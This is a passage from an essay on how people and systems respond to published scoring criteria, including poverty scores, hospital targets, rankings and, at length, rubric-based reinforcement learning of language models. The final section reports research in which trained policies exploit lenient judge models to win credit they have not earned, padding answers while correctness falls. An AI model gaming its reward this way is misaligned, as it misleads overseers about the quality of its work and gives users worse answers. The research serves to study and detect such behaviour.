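This is the kind of evidence that Panadero and Jonsson had complained about six years earlier. Bennett describes one session and has no comparison group of students who grew up without rubrics. The assignment had no rubric, so the link to rubrics is his inference. Students may also ask about margins because the question is easy to ask in front of a class, or because other teachers have taken off marks for wrong margins.

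The questions they asked also have little to do with the criteria in a good rubric. Campbell and Bokhove, drawing on the work of Susan Brookhart, contrast surface criteria such as "has three sources" with substantive ones such as using a variety of relevant, credible sources. Someone who has learned from surface criteria will ask how many sources to include, while substantive criteria might have prompted the questions about evidence that Bennett hoped to hear. His complaint may therefore apply to bad rubrics more than to rubrics in general.

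But the classroom studies don't refute him either, because most of them compare students during or soon after a lesson and can't show the effects of 16 years of rubrics. Students could do better on every assignment that comes with a rubric and still become worse at working without one.

Bennett still uses written criteria, but he now asks students to propose the criteria for their final project before they start work. He also suggests giving students several unlabelled samples of different quality, then having them rank the samples and explain what makes the best ones better. Both exercises produce a list of criteria that the students have worked out for themselves. A manager could do the same with engineers and old design documents, and might discover missing criteria. Bennett reports no results from these exercises yet.

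Campbell and Bokhove suggest another approach, adapted from Panadero and Jonsson, which they call the disappearing rubric. The teacher starts the year with criteria that apply to many tasks and gradually removes them as students learn them. This would help to test Bennett's claim, because students' work should get worse as the criteria disappear if they have come to depend on the list, but not if they have learned what good work is. Panadero and colleagues call for research on such long-term effects, and on whether students can use what they learned from a rubric in other subjects with different teachers.

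## Public bodies, universities and companies that published their criteria

Unlike the classroom studies, the records of public bodies and companies can show, sometimes over many years, how people respond to written criteria when their income or career depends on the score. But these organisations seldom introduced their criteria as experiments, so each change in behaviour might have another cause.

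### Colombia's poverty score

In the early 1990s Colombia's government decided to direct more of its social spending to the poor. To find them, it set up a survey known as SISBEN, or the Census of the Poor. Interviewers asked families about their housing, schooling, work and income, and a formula turned the answers to about 24 questions into a score from 0 (poorest) to 100. Urban families who scored 47 or less were eligible for subsidised health insurance.

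Local officials ran the interviews and processed the answers with a program from the central government. Some time after July 1997, the government also gave them the scoring formula in a presentation and a pamphlet. According to Camacho and Conover's online appendix, the formula gave a family 2.14 points for owning one to three basic appliances and no points for owning none. A family that owned one appliance and scored 49 could qualify if an official recorded that it owned none, because its score would fall to 46.86.

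Camacho and Conover (2010), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, examined the records of about 18 million people from 1994 to 2003. Living conditions don't change abruptly at the eligibility cutoff, a score of 47, so honest interviews should find about as many families just below it as just above it. If far more are just below, somebody has probably moved families across. Camacho and Conover estimated the share of interviews on each side of the cutoff and took the difference.

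| Year of interview | Drop in the share of interviews at the eligibility line |
|---|---|
| 1994 to 1997 | Between 0.02 and 0.08, never statistically significant |
| 1998 | 0.87 |
| 1999 | 1.21 |
| 2000 | 1.42 |
| 2001 | 1.68 |
| 2002 | 1.57 |
| 2003 | 1.55 |

The figures appear to be percentage points for each point of the score. On a 100-point scale, each point accounts for 1% of interviews on average, so a drop of 1.5 is large.

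Camacho and Conover recalculated the scores from the recorded answers and found the same jump, so most of the cheats had altered the answers rather than the scores. About 415,000 people belonged to families whose answers were suspiciously similar to those of other families in the same municipality and month. Of these people, 97% scored below 47, compared with half of those in a national household survey in 1993. One municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people from different neighbourhoods on a single day and gave them all a score of 31. The same supervisor, coordinator and data entry clerk appeared on all the records, which points to cheating by officials rather than families.

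Camacho and Conover roughly estimate that someone changed the scores of about 3 million people in a country of 40 million, equal to about a third of the number who should have been eligible. Some of those people may have needed the help anyway, in which case the formula would have wrongly excluded them.

Colombia's 1999 recession, which made many families poorer, would have lowered scores all along the scale rather than piling families up just under 47. Any improvement in how officials found poor neighbourhoods would also have shifted the whole distribution. Camacho and Conover applied the formula to household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003, which had no bearing on benefits, and found no jump there. They also counted the combinations of answers that lead to each score and confirmed that the formula doesn't create a jump by itself.

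The effect of the formula is harder to separate from the effect of the eligibility line. At first many people thought an interview was enough to qualify, and local politicians arranged extra interviews around elections. People gradually learned they needed a low score, which gave politicians a reason to supply one. The formula showed officials how to produce low scores, but demand for them was growing around the same time.

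Camacho and Conover found that, in the six months before a mayoral election, the excess of scores just below the cutoff was larger in municipalities where the previous election had been close. They found no such relationship at other times. The pre-election estimate rests on only 132 observations, but it fits their view that politicians were exchanging low scores for votes.

For the second census, which started in 2003, the government wrote a new questionnaire and kept the new formula secret. Camacho and Conover cite a 2008 study by Bottia and colleagues that documents individuals still manipulating the census.

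Colombia's officials knew the formula and controlled the records. A manager would create a similar problem by letting engineers score their own work and promoting everyone above a fixed total. If someone else scores the work, an engineer who knows the rubric still has to persuade that person.

### The eight-minute ambulance target

In 2001 the English government began rating hospital trusts, which each run one or more public hospitals, from zero to three stars every year. National newspapers published the ratings, which depended mainly on a few key targets. Six of the 12 trusts that got no stars in the first year lost their chief executives. Ambulance services joined the system in 2002.

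England's ambulance services already had a target of reaching 75% of "category A" calls, those that might be immediately life-threatening, within eight minutes. Wales had the same target and 2001 deadline but no star ratings. In *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls*, Bevan and Hamblin (2009) used this difference to study what happens when a published criterion starts to affect reputations and jobs.

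England's services had several standards for response times, and these counted towards the stars to different degrees.

| Standard | Role in the star ratings | Services meeting it in 2000–01 | Services meeting it in 2004–05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% of category A calls within 8 minutes | Key target | 3 of 32 | 26 of 31 |
| 95% of category A calls within 14 minutes (urban) or 19 (rural) | Key target | 19 of 32 | 25 of 31 |
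| 95% of less urgent calls within 14 or 19 minutes | Minor target until 2004 | 13 of 32 | 7 of 31 |
| 75% of less urgent calls within 8 minutes | None | 1 of 32 | 1 of 31 |

The services improved most on the target that was hardest to meet and mattered most to their rating, and made almost no progress on the standard that didn't count towards it. The fall in the third row is partly due to a change in the target during 2004–05, but the number had already fallen to 11 the year before. This looks like a fairly mild case of effort substitution, since the services neglected the less urgent calls but didn't abandon them.

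In Wales, the ambulance service missed the target and the government lowered it, first to 65% and then to 60%. The service missed both lower targets too. Publishing a criterion had little effect there when failing to meet it had no consequences.

Still, the Welsh service had other problems, including old vehicles, rigid shifts and failed attempts to buy new equipment. Its auditors also blamed poor leadership and management. These problems may explain some of the gap between the two countries, although managers who feared for their jobs might have fixed them sooner. Money doesn't explain the gap, because Wales spent more per person than rural services in England did.

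The English services did not all report their response times honestly, and about a third had "corrected" them. Inspectors from the Commission for Health Improvement, a public regulator, checked the times much as Camacho and Conover checked the poverty scores. They used the number of calls that took between seven and eight minutes to predict how many should have taken between eight and nine. Some services had a spike at eight minutes and far too few calls just over it.

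The inspectors estimated that even the most dramatic corrections improved a service's reported performance by at most 6%, while some services had improved by up to 20% since 1999. Corrections therefore don't account for most of the gain. But the inspectors' check can't detect whether staff started the clock late or moved a call to another category after the ambulance had arrived. The share of emergency calls classed as category A varied fivefold between services, which is more than differences between patients can explain.

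Inspection didn't stop the practice. An audit reported in 2006 found that six of the 31 services had failed to record response times accurately. The earlier inspectors had named Wiltshire's service as one of the worst offenders, and its control room staff changed the times of nearly 600 category A calls between April 2005 and July 2006.

Even an accurate response time is only a proxy for saving lives. The government had estimated that meeting the eight-minute target could save up to 1,800 people under 75 with heart attacks each year. A Scottish study found that about 6% of people whose hearts had stopped survived to leave hospital when an ambulance arrived within 14 minutes. It estimated that 8% would survive if the ambulance arrived within eight minutes, and 10% if it arrived within five. The chance of survival doesn't change abruptly at eight minutes, but staff complained that arriving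 in 8.01 minutes counted as a failure even if they saved the patient. Some services allegedly moved ambulances from the countryside into towns, where they could reach more people within the target time.

Bevan and Hamblin suggest also recording how often ambulance crews get a patient's heart beating again. If response times improve and this figure doesn't, somebody should find out why. The figure would be an independent check, like a reader who judges an essay without having seen the rubric.

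### Hospital waiting times in England

*What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) collects evidence of how hospitals met their targets. One target was that patients should spend no more than four hours in an accident and emergency department (A&E). According to official figures, the share of patients who stayed longer fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in the spring of 2004.

In 2004–05 hospitals reported that 96% of patients had spent less than four hours in A&E, but only 77% of patients in an independent survey said they had. The survey figure was up from 69% two years earlier, so patients did notice an improvement. Some may have misjudged how long they waited, but a gap of 19 percentage points is large.

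Bevan and Hood describe how hospitals met targets without serving the targets' purpose. Some drafted in extra staff and cancelled operations during the weeks when the government measured performance. Some kept patients in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours, because the wait was counted from when patients entered the building. Emergency patients were also not supposed to wait more than 12 hours on a trolley for a bed, so hospitals put trolleys in hallways and called them beds.

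The worst example was an eye department that had a target for new patients but none for those who needed to return. It saw new patients on time by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, and at least 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result. This effort substitution did more harm than the false records that Bevan and Hood describe elsewhere.

Nobody audited the figures systematically, so Bevan and Hood couldn't say how much of the reported improvement was genuine. They showed that gaming happened and could be serious, but they couldn't tell from known cases how common it was.

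Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2008), in *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care*, looked for effects on the average patient's wait for planned treatment. English hospitals had to ensure that no patient was waiting more than 18 months by March 2001, and the limit then fell in steps to six months by the end of 2005. Scotland also had limits, but didn't publish each hospital's results or threaten hospital managers. The researchers estimated the effect of the English policy by subtracting the change in Scotland after 2000 from the change in England.

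The average wait fell by 13 days relative to Scotland. For the patients who waited longest (those at the 90th percentile), the wait fell by 55 days. The shortest waits grew by about a day. Hospitals shortened waits partly by admitting about 11% more patients for planned treatment than they would have if they had followed the Scottish trend.

Care elsewhere didn't appear to get worse as a result. The targets had no detectable effect on how long patients stayed in hospital or on the number of emergency admissions. Deaths within 30 days of an emergency admission for a heart attack fell by 2.1 percentage points relative to Scotland, from an average of about 16%. Propper and colleagues couldn't tell from the national figures whether very urgent patients waited longer, because the two countries had begun to diverge before the policy. But within England, hospitals under more pressure from the target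 were no slower to treat urgent cases.

They did find signs of list manipulation. Hospitals could "suspend" patients who weren't ready for treatment or remove them from the list altogether, and neither group counted towards the target. The share of waiting patients who were about to exceed the limit varied between hospitals. When that share rose by one percentage point, an average hospital admitted about 40 more patients over the next quarter, removed about 14 more from the list and suspended about eight more.

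Some of those 22 people may have had treatment elsewhere or been too ill for surgery. Others may have gone without care, and the mortality figures wouldn't show it, because they cover only patients the hospitals treated. A national death rate also doesn't count the 25 people who lost their sight. Bevan and Hood's cases are therefore compatible with Propper and colleagues' averages, and the targets helped most patients but badly harmed a few.

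The English health service also received more money in these years. When Propper and colleagues allowed for differences in spending, staff and patients' needs, the estimated fall in waiting times grew slightly, so money alone is unlikely to explain the fall. The extra money may still have made the targets easier to meet honestly, because a hospital that can hire another surgeon has less reason to tamper with its waiting list. Propper and colleagues also suggest that staff worked harder because almost everyone agreed that the waits were too long.

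### When bunching saves lives

Studies of the four-hour target in A&E were similarly favourable. Kelman and Friedman's *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction*, which used data from all 155 hospital trusts in England, found dramatic improvements in waiting times between 2003 and 2006 and no evidence of the side effects that critics had predicted.

Yet the recorded departure times look suspicious. The King's Fund, a British health policy charity, cites a 2009 analysis in which 66% of patients admitted to a ward left A&E in the last ten minutes before the four-hour deadline, compared with 21% of all patients. On a graph this would be a spike just inside the limit, like the ones in the Colombian scores and the ambulance times.

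Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2023), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, used this bunching to estimate the target's effects. They inferred from the shape of the distribution how long patients would have stayed without a deadline, then compared the outcomes. The target cut the time that affected patients spent in A&E by 21 minutes. It also distorted doctors' decisions, leading them to order more treatment and admit more people, but it reduced mortality by 14%.

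The Institute for Fiscal Studies, a British research institute, reports that the risk of dying within a year of the visit fell from 9% to 8.7% among affected patients. That amounts to about 15,000 fewer deaths in 2012–13. The cost per year of healthy life was within the range the health service normally accepts.

Evidence on crowding and on how ill the patients were, in Gruber and colleagues' 2019 draft, strongly suggests that the shorter waits saved these lives, though the extra treatment could have done so instead. The estimate is weaker than one based on a comparison with hospitals that didn't have the target, because every English hospital had it and there are no good records from before it. The estimate also depends on when the researchers inferred that patients would have left without the target.

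A jump at a threshold shows that people responded to it, but not how. Colombian officials recorded people as poorer than they were and some ambulance services altered their recorded response times, while A&E staff did move patients sooner. Distinguishing false records from real changes requires checking an outcome that the people under pressure don't record themselves, such as deaths.

### Rankings in public

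The star ratings threatened managers' jobs as well as their reputations, so the English cases don't show the effect of either threat alone. Bevan and Hamblin describe an American experiment by Judith Hibbard and colleagues that comes closer to separating them. The researchers publicised a report that ranked 24 Wisconsin hospitals by their rates of death and complications, with copies in newspapers and libraries. At a second set of hospitals, only the managers received the report, and a third set received nothing.

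The hospitals in the public report made significantly greater efforts to improve than either of the other groups. Managers of the hospitals with poor scores acted because they were worried about their reputation. Fear of losing patients doesn't seem to be the reason, since managers in the public-report group didn't expect the report to affect their market share, and it didn't. The comparison doesn't show what effect the criteria themselves had, because they were much the same whether or not the results were public.

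Reputation also counts heavily in the ranking of American law schools by *U.S. News & World Report*, which publishes its formula as well as the results. Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder's *Rankings and Reactivity* (2007) draws on interviews with law school administrators and professors. At the time, 40% of a school's score came from surveys of its reputation among academics, lawyers and judges. Another 25% came from its selectivity, 20% from its graduates' success in finding work, and 15% from its resources. Results on the law school admission test made up the largest part of the selectivity score.

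Schools moved money towards what the formula counted. They gave larger scholarships to applicants with high test scores, which left less for applicants in financial need, and they sent glossy brochures to the people who answered the reputation surveys. Some placed students with lower scores in part-time programmes, which the formula left out at the time. Espeland and Sauder also argue that a ranking can be self-fulfilling. If students and survey respondents rely on last year's list, a school that drops a few places for trivial reasons may get weaker applicants and a poorer reputation the following year.

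Other pressures could explain some of this. Law schools were competing for students and donors anyway, and administrators may find it convenient to blame the magazine for unpopular decisions. Interviews can't show how much schools would have spent on scholarships without a ranking. The part-time programmes are stronger evidence of the ranking's influence, because putting weaker students in a category the ranking doesn't count improves a school's rank without changing who studies there.

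Something similar happened in the English ambulance services, which could also choose the category for each case. Both criteria were precise numbers, but the people being judged controlled which cases those numbers covered.

### Testing whether a measure has lost its meaning

Law schools had no agreed measure of the value of a good legal education, so nobody could check whether the ranking became less accurate. Pascal Courty and Gerald Marschke tried to check this for a measure of job training in *A General Test for Distortions in Performance Measures* (2008).

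Courty and Marschke studied the programme under the Job Training Partnership Act, through which the American government paid local agencies to train people with poor job prospects and so raise their earnings. Since nobody can observe what a trainee would have earned without the training, the government rewarded agencies for results that were easier to measure, such as the share of trainees who had a job on leaving the programme. It changed the measures over time, which let the researchers compare how informative a measure was with and without a reward attached.

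Courty and Marschke call a measure distorted if its link with true value weakens once it is rewarded. Suppose that, before any reward, each additional trainee who leaves with a job is associated with a $2,000 increase in the earnings that training adds. The government then starts paying agencies for each job. If agencies respond only by training people better, the link should hold. If they also find ways to raise the job figure that do nothing for earnings, each additional job will be associated with a smaller gain, say $1,200.

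Courty and Marschke found evidence of this weakening in the programme's data. Their study is close to a direct test of Goodhart's law. Their earlier research on the same programme identified one way agencies could improve their measured results. Agencies had some freedom to decide when a trainee had officially left, so they could keep an unemployed trainee enrolled until that person found a job.

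A change in the labour market or in who applied for training might also weaken the link between having a job and gaining from the programme. The true gain is hard to estimate, and errors in the estimate could hide or exaggerate a change. The study examined a number that agencies could time to their advantage, so it doesn't settle how quickly a criterion that readers have to interpret would lose its meaning.

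Before showing engineers the rubric, a manager could still apply this method by scoring old design documents and counting the serious faults each system later had. If higher-scoring documents go with fewer faults, but that link weakens after engineers start working to the rubric, some engineers are probably raising their scores in ways that don't reduce faults. A team may produce too few documents for a reliable answer, but a company with hundreds of engineers would have enough.

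### A platform that hid its score

A large online platform for hiring skilled freelancers did the opposite, replacing a rating that workers understood with one they didn't. Hatim Rahman (2021) describes the results in *The Invisible Cage*. He spent more than three years interviewing people, collecting documents and observing the site as a registered user.

Freelancers' ratings used to be based on the scores that clients gave them. Freelancers knew how the ratings worked, but ratings had become so high that clients could hardly tell one freelancer from another. To separate them again, the platform introduced a new score, calculated by an algorithm whose criteria it kept secret. Freelancers cared about the new score as much as the old rating because it affected who got work, but they no longer knew how to raise it.

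Some tried different ways of working to see what would change their score. Others did less on the platform to protect their score. Their response depended on how successful they were, how much of their income came from the platform, and whether their score had already fallen. Rahman's title refers to the position this left them in, where the platform still controlled their behaviour but they couldn't predict what it would reward or when that would change.

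Because the criteria were secret, the freelancers spent time guessing at them and sometimes turned down work. A freelancer whose score fell couldn't learn from the drop. In the theory of opacity, people at least know the criteria. These freelancers didn't, so they had no list of useful things to spread their effort over.

Secrecy may not be the only cause of the freelancers' unhappiness. Almost everyone had looked excellent before the new score, and those who fell behind would have been unhappy with a transparent score too. Rahman had no comparison group whose ratings became harsher while the criteria stayed public. The study also doesn't establish whether clients got better work, so it shows more clearly how secrecy affected workers than whether secrecy was worthwhile for the platform.

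A manager could avoid much of this harm and keep some uncertainty by telling engineers every criterion on the rubric but not which design document would be examined closely that quarter. Engineers would have reason to write every document carefully, and someone with a poor rating could still find out what to improve.

### Employees who inflate their AI use

In 2026, employees at several technology companies began using AI tools more than their work required because their usage was being counted. This practice, known as tokenmaxxing, occurred at Meta, though the company disputes that token counts affected performance reviews.

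The other specific case is Amazon, which had recently closed an internal leaderboard of activity on its AI development platform, according to a June 2026 report by SHRM, an American association for human resources professionals. Some employees had reportedly set AI agents to do unnecessary tasks to climb the ranking, and costs rose without a matching benefit to the business. SHRM's article relies on other reports and doesn't say how many employees were involved or how much it cost.

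The article doesn't show that a place on the leaderboard affected anyone's pay or promotion, so the Amazon employees may have been competing for status, or just for fun. Some of the apparently useless tasks may also have been genuine experiments with a new tool, which companies wanted when they started promoting its use. Such experiments can raise costs even if nobody is gaming the leaderboard.

The rest of the article is opinion and forecast. Jake Paul, an analyst at the research firm Kyle and Co, predicted that within 12 months many large companies would rate employees on "AI fluency", based on some count of their AI usage. If that count affected pay, he argued, employees would rationally respond by making a show of working. He also said that IBM had once judged engineers by lines of code, which led to bloated software. The article gives no figures for that story, which managers have long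 told as a warning.

His prediction is plausible, given how ambulance services and law schools responded to measures that were easier to defend than token counts. But neither Meta nor Amazon is a documented case of employees inflating their AI use at a company that confirmed such use counted in reviews. To show that a review criterion caused the waste, a company would need to compare usage before and after adding the criterion and check whether the extra use produced anything. Paul suggests separating whether employees use the tools at all, which a company can reasonably ask when it introduces them, from how well employees do their jobs, which token counts can't measure.

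## Language models trained on rubrics: what rose and what fell

Researchers who train a language model on a rubric can keep a copy from before the training, give both versions the same questions, and ask judges that have never seen the rubric which answers are better. By contrast, no one can observe a hospital over the same decade both with and without its targets, and the classroom reviews describe no study in which readers who hadn't seen the rubric judged students' work as a whole.

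### One round of training

Researchers call the model in training the policy, because it acts as a rule for producing answers. A round of rubric-based reinforcement learning has five steps:

1. Someone, usually another language model, writes a rubric for each training question and gives every criterion a weight.
2. The policy receives the question, but not the rubric, and writes several answers, often 16.
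3. A judge model receives the question, an answer and the rubric, and decides whether each criterion is true of the answer.
4. A program combines the yes-or-no verdicts into one number, the reward.
5. The training algorithm adjusts the policy so that answers with above-average rewards become more probable and the rest less probable.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, calculate the reward as

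R = (Σ wₖgₖ + Σ |wₖ|(1 − gₖ)) / Σ |wₖ|

Here wₖ is the weight of criterion k, and gₖ is 1 if the judge marks the criterion as true of the answer and 0 if not. The first sum covers things the answer should do, which have positive weights. The second covers faults, which have negative weights, so an answer earns points for each fault it avoids. Dividing by the total weight keeps the reward between 0 and 1.

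*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes the rubric for a question about how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg man with dangerously acidic blood should receive in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 mEq (milliequivalents, a unit of amount), but the reference answer recommends only about 150 mEq at first, because correcting the acidity too quickly is risky.

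Suppose the policy writes two answers. The short one recommends about 150 mEq over four hours and explains why the patient shouldn't get the full dose at once. The long one works through the formula, repeats the patient's test results, notes that such severe acidosis needs cautious treatment, and then recommends the full 780 mEq.

| Criterion, shortened | Weight | True of the short answer? | True of the long answer? |
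|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the bicarbonate formula | 5 | No | Yes |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 5 | Yes | No |
| Explains why the first dose is only partial | 4 | Yes | No |
| Shows that 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780, then notes the safer dose | 3 | No | No |
| Uses the patient's weight and test results | 3 | No | Yes |
| Says the test results mean severe acidosis that needs caution | 2 | No | Yes |
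| Fault: gives the full dose without mentioning the risk | −1 | No | Yes |
| Reward | | 10/23 = 0.43 | 10/23 = 0.43 |

The answers tie, even though the long one recommends five times the safe dose, because under additive scoring the points for arithmetic and repetition offset the mistake. If the judge also overlooks the second half of the fourth criterion, the long answer gains three points and wins 0.57 to 0.43.

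The usual training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation, adjusts each reward by subtracting the average for all answers to the same question and dividing by their standard deviation. If the 16 answers average 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.10, the short answer gets −0.65 and the long one, with the judge's mistake, gets +0.65. The update then makes the policy more likely to write answers like the long one and less likely to write ones like the short one.

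### The case for training on rubrics

Despite this weakness, rubrics often train models better than a single overall rating does. Gunjal and colleagues at Scale AI, an AI data company, trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on about 20,000 medical questions and a similar number of science questions. In one version, the judge rated each answer from 1 to 10 without a list of criteria. The best version with rubrics scored up to 31% higher than that one, in relative terms, on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations scored on criteria written by physicians. It scored up to 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions.

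The smaller gain is more convincing because a multiple-choice question has a right answer, and padding doesn't raise the score. On HealthBench, GPT-4o-mini judged the responses in both training and testing, so any wording it wrongly accepted would have raised both scores.

The comparison also gave the rubric version extra information, because the model that wrote the rubrics was given a good answer to each question. Gunjal and colleagues varied whether the model received these answers in a smaller experiment.

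| What the judge had during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Neither a rubric nor a reference answer | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric written with a reference answer | 35.9% |

A list of criteria and a good example were each worth about eight points, and the two together were worth twelve.

In the best version, the judge read the whole list and then gave a single rating from 1 to 10, a method between scoring by rubric and holistic judgement. The weighted sum did less well overall, but it is easier to inspect.

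In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) had a language model write checklists for 130,000 instructions that people had sent to chatbots. A judge model scored answers from 0 to 100 on each item, sometimes with the help of a small program for tasks such as counting words, and the researchers took a weighted average of the scores. They then trained the policy on pairs of answers collected in advance, making the higher-scoring answer in each pair more probable.

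They also tried the same judge model without the checklist. On InFoBench, a test of how many parts of a detailed instruction an answer follows, the model scored 78.1% before this training. Training on the judge's overall scores lowered that to 76.1%, while training on checklist scores raised it to 84.1%. Of the methods they tried, only the checklists improved results on all five tests.

On AlpacaEval, though, which measures how often a judge prefers an answer overall, a reward model trained on people's preferences did much better than the checklists (44.8% against 36.2%). Each method did best on the kind of test it resembles. In early experiments, the policy also sometimes gamed the checklists by writing an overview of an answer instead of the answer itself. Viswanathan and colleagues therefore added a criterion against excessive or off-topic material to every list and gave it the highest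 possible weight.

In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write research plans and asked human experts in machine learning to compare its plans with the original model's. The experts preferred the trained model's plans 70% of the time and gave them an average score of 7.9 out of 10, compared with 7.3 for the original's. They also marked the plans against the rubric, so they knew the criteria when judging. The result is therefore better evidence that people accept the criteria than that the plans improved in ways the criteria leave out.

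### Checking the judge with a panel

Mahmoud and colleagues, some of whom had worked on *Rubrics as Rewards*, studied how much of a rise in reward reflected real improvement. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a version of the same small model already trained to follow instructions, on 12,519 medical questions and 19,806 science questions. The questions came with rubrics from RubricHub, a collection written by language models.

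Each subject had two training runs, which differed only in the judge model. The weak judge was GPT-4o-mini, which Gunjal and colleagues had also used. The strong judge was GPT-OSS-120B, which costs substantially more to run. A panel of three stronger models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) also scored the answers, but the policy never trained on those evaluation scores.

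Before training, the researchers compared the judges' verdicts on the original model's answers with the panel's majority view. The strong judge agreed with the panel 92% of the time in both subjects. The weak judge agreed 83% of the time in medicine and 76% in science, and most of its mistakes were too lenient. In science, it wrongly passed a criterion in 19.8% of cases and wrongly failed one in 4.4%. Wrongly passing a criterion is the more dangerous mistake because training reinforces whatever earned the undeserved points.

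### Points the answers hadn't earned

To measure the training judge's errors, Mahmoud and colleagues tested the policy on 300 questions in each subject every 25 training steps. They took the criteria that the judge now passed but hadn't passed at the previous test, and calculated what share of them, by weight, all three panel members rejected.

| Training run | Share of new credit the panel rejected |
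|---|---|
| Medicine, weak judge | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Science, weak judge | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medicine, strong judge | Stayed between 15% and 21% |
| Science, strong judge | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

Versions of the policy with 2 and 4.5 times as many parameters showed the same rise of about 25 percentage points in medicine under the weak judge.

Some of the progress can be real even as the share of mistakes rises, because the share is a percentage of new credit, and mistakes make up more of that credit as the policy runs out of real improvements. By the panel's scoring, the medical policy under the weak judge improved from 0.25 to 0.38 by about the middle of training, then slipped to 0.36. The weak judge's reward didn't show when to stop, because it kept rising until the end of training, or nearly.

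HealthBench scores followed a similar course. Under the weak judge, they rose from 0.214 to a peak of 0.293 and then fell to 0.277. That is a loss of about a fifth of the gain, although Mahmoud and colleagues, who reported these scores, say a quarter. Under the strong judge, scores reached 0.319 and stayed close to it.

The researchers had language models describe and sort 53,447 cases in which the judges gave credit by mistake. The cases fell into three groups of similar size. The examples here apply each kind of mistake to the bicarbonate question.

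| Mistake | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | The answer shows the calculation but never notes the safer dose |
| Treating something unstated as stated | 34.6% | The answer recommends 150 mEq without giving a reason, and the judge supplies the reason itself |
| Matching too loosely | 29.4% | The answer says to give bicarbonate cautiously, and the judge counts this as recommending about 150 mEq over four hours |

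The first kind of mistake persisted even though the judge was instructed to fail a criterion with several parts if any part was missing. The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but the proportions of each kind were nearly the same.

Some of the 15% to 21% that the panel rejected may have been the panel's mistakes. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the models' verdicts with those of human experts on a separate set of answers, using a measure of agreement on which 100 is perfect. In medicine, the strong judge matched the experts as well as the panel did, scoring 80.2 against the panel members' 79.7 to 80.9. The weak judge scored 76.3.

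The weak judge was only about four points behind on this test, yet by the end of training most of the new credit it gave in medicine was undeserved. Its accuracy on ordinary answers poorly predicted its accuracy on answers from a model trained to maximise its scores.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) deliberately produced this kind of reward hacking in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They added known biases to a judge model, which let them identify when a policy began to exploit those biases. This is stronger evidence that a judge's errors cause reward hacking, because the researchers controlled the errors.

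### What happens when the policy can read the rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues also tried putting the rubric in the model's instructions. In medicine, the panel gave the untrained model 0.75 with the rubric and 0.25 without it. Training under the weak judge never raised the model's score above 0.38 when it answered without the rubric.

Much of that difference is probably just information. A criterion that says to recommend about 150 mEq gives away the dose.

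The researchers measured how much lower a probability the policy assigned to its rubric-guided answers when the rubric was withheld. Under the weak judge, this gap stopped shrinking at about the time the panel's scores stopped rising. A developer could use the gap to decide when to stop training, without paying for a panel of expensive judges.

### Higher scores for worse answers

The second problem is harder to fix with a better judge, because it appeared when the judge was applying the rubric fairly well. Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers to 500 questions from the medical model trained under the strong judge and from the untrained model. The three panel models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of the questions when they had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's on 78.4% when they judged without it.

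Without the rubric, the judges also rated the answers from 1 to 7 on several qualities.

| Quality | Untrained model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Only completeness rose. Sadler told teachers who were testing a list of criteria to look for work like this, which does well on the list but isn't very good.

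The overall rating fell more under the weak judge than under the strong one. In medicine it fell by about 2.3 points under the weak judge and about 1 under the strong judge, and in science by about 1.7 and 0.3. Each of the four settings had only one training run, so chance may account for some of the differences between them, but the rating fell in all four.

The judges without the rubric were still, in effect, following a general one. Their instructions listed the five qualities, placed special emphasis on false claims, and ranked a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. This guidance is reasonable, especially as judge models tend to favour length, but judges with other instructions might have rated the trained model more favourably. No doctors or patients compared the two sets of answers.

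The instructions also affect how to read the fall in correctness, because the scale counted false claims. An answer with one or two got a 5, and an answer with three or four got a 3. A model that gets one claim in ten wrong would therefore get a 5 for an answer with ten claims and a 3 for an answer with 30. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters during training, so part of the fall may have come from longer answers rather than lower accuracy per claim. The extra false claims still matter to a patient, who could act on any of them.

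### Nine-tenths of the weight

Mahmoud and colleagues suspected that the rubrics themselves encouraged long answers. They had a language model sort 12,956 criteria from the rubrics for 500 medical questions. Criteria that an answer meets by including something accounted for 90.2% of the weight, and those it meets by avoiding something accounted for 8.6%.

| What the criterion checks | Share of weight | Met before training | Met after training |
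|---|---|---|---|
| States a specific fact | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| Lists items, such as symptoms | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Uses a certain style or format | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| Includes a safety warning | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Mentions a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| Avoids a particular fault | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
| Contains no errors | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |

Altogether, the policy met 42.5% of presence criteria after training, up from 27.6%, while the figure for absence criteria slipped from 51.6% to 49.6%. (Both figures take the weights into account.)

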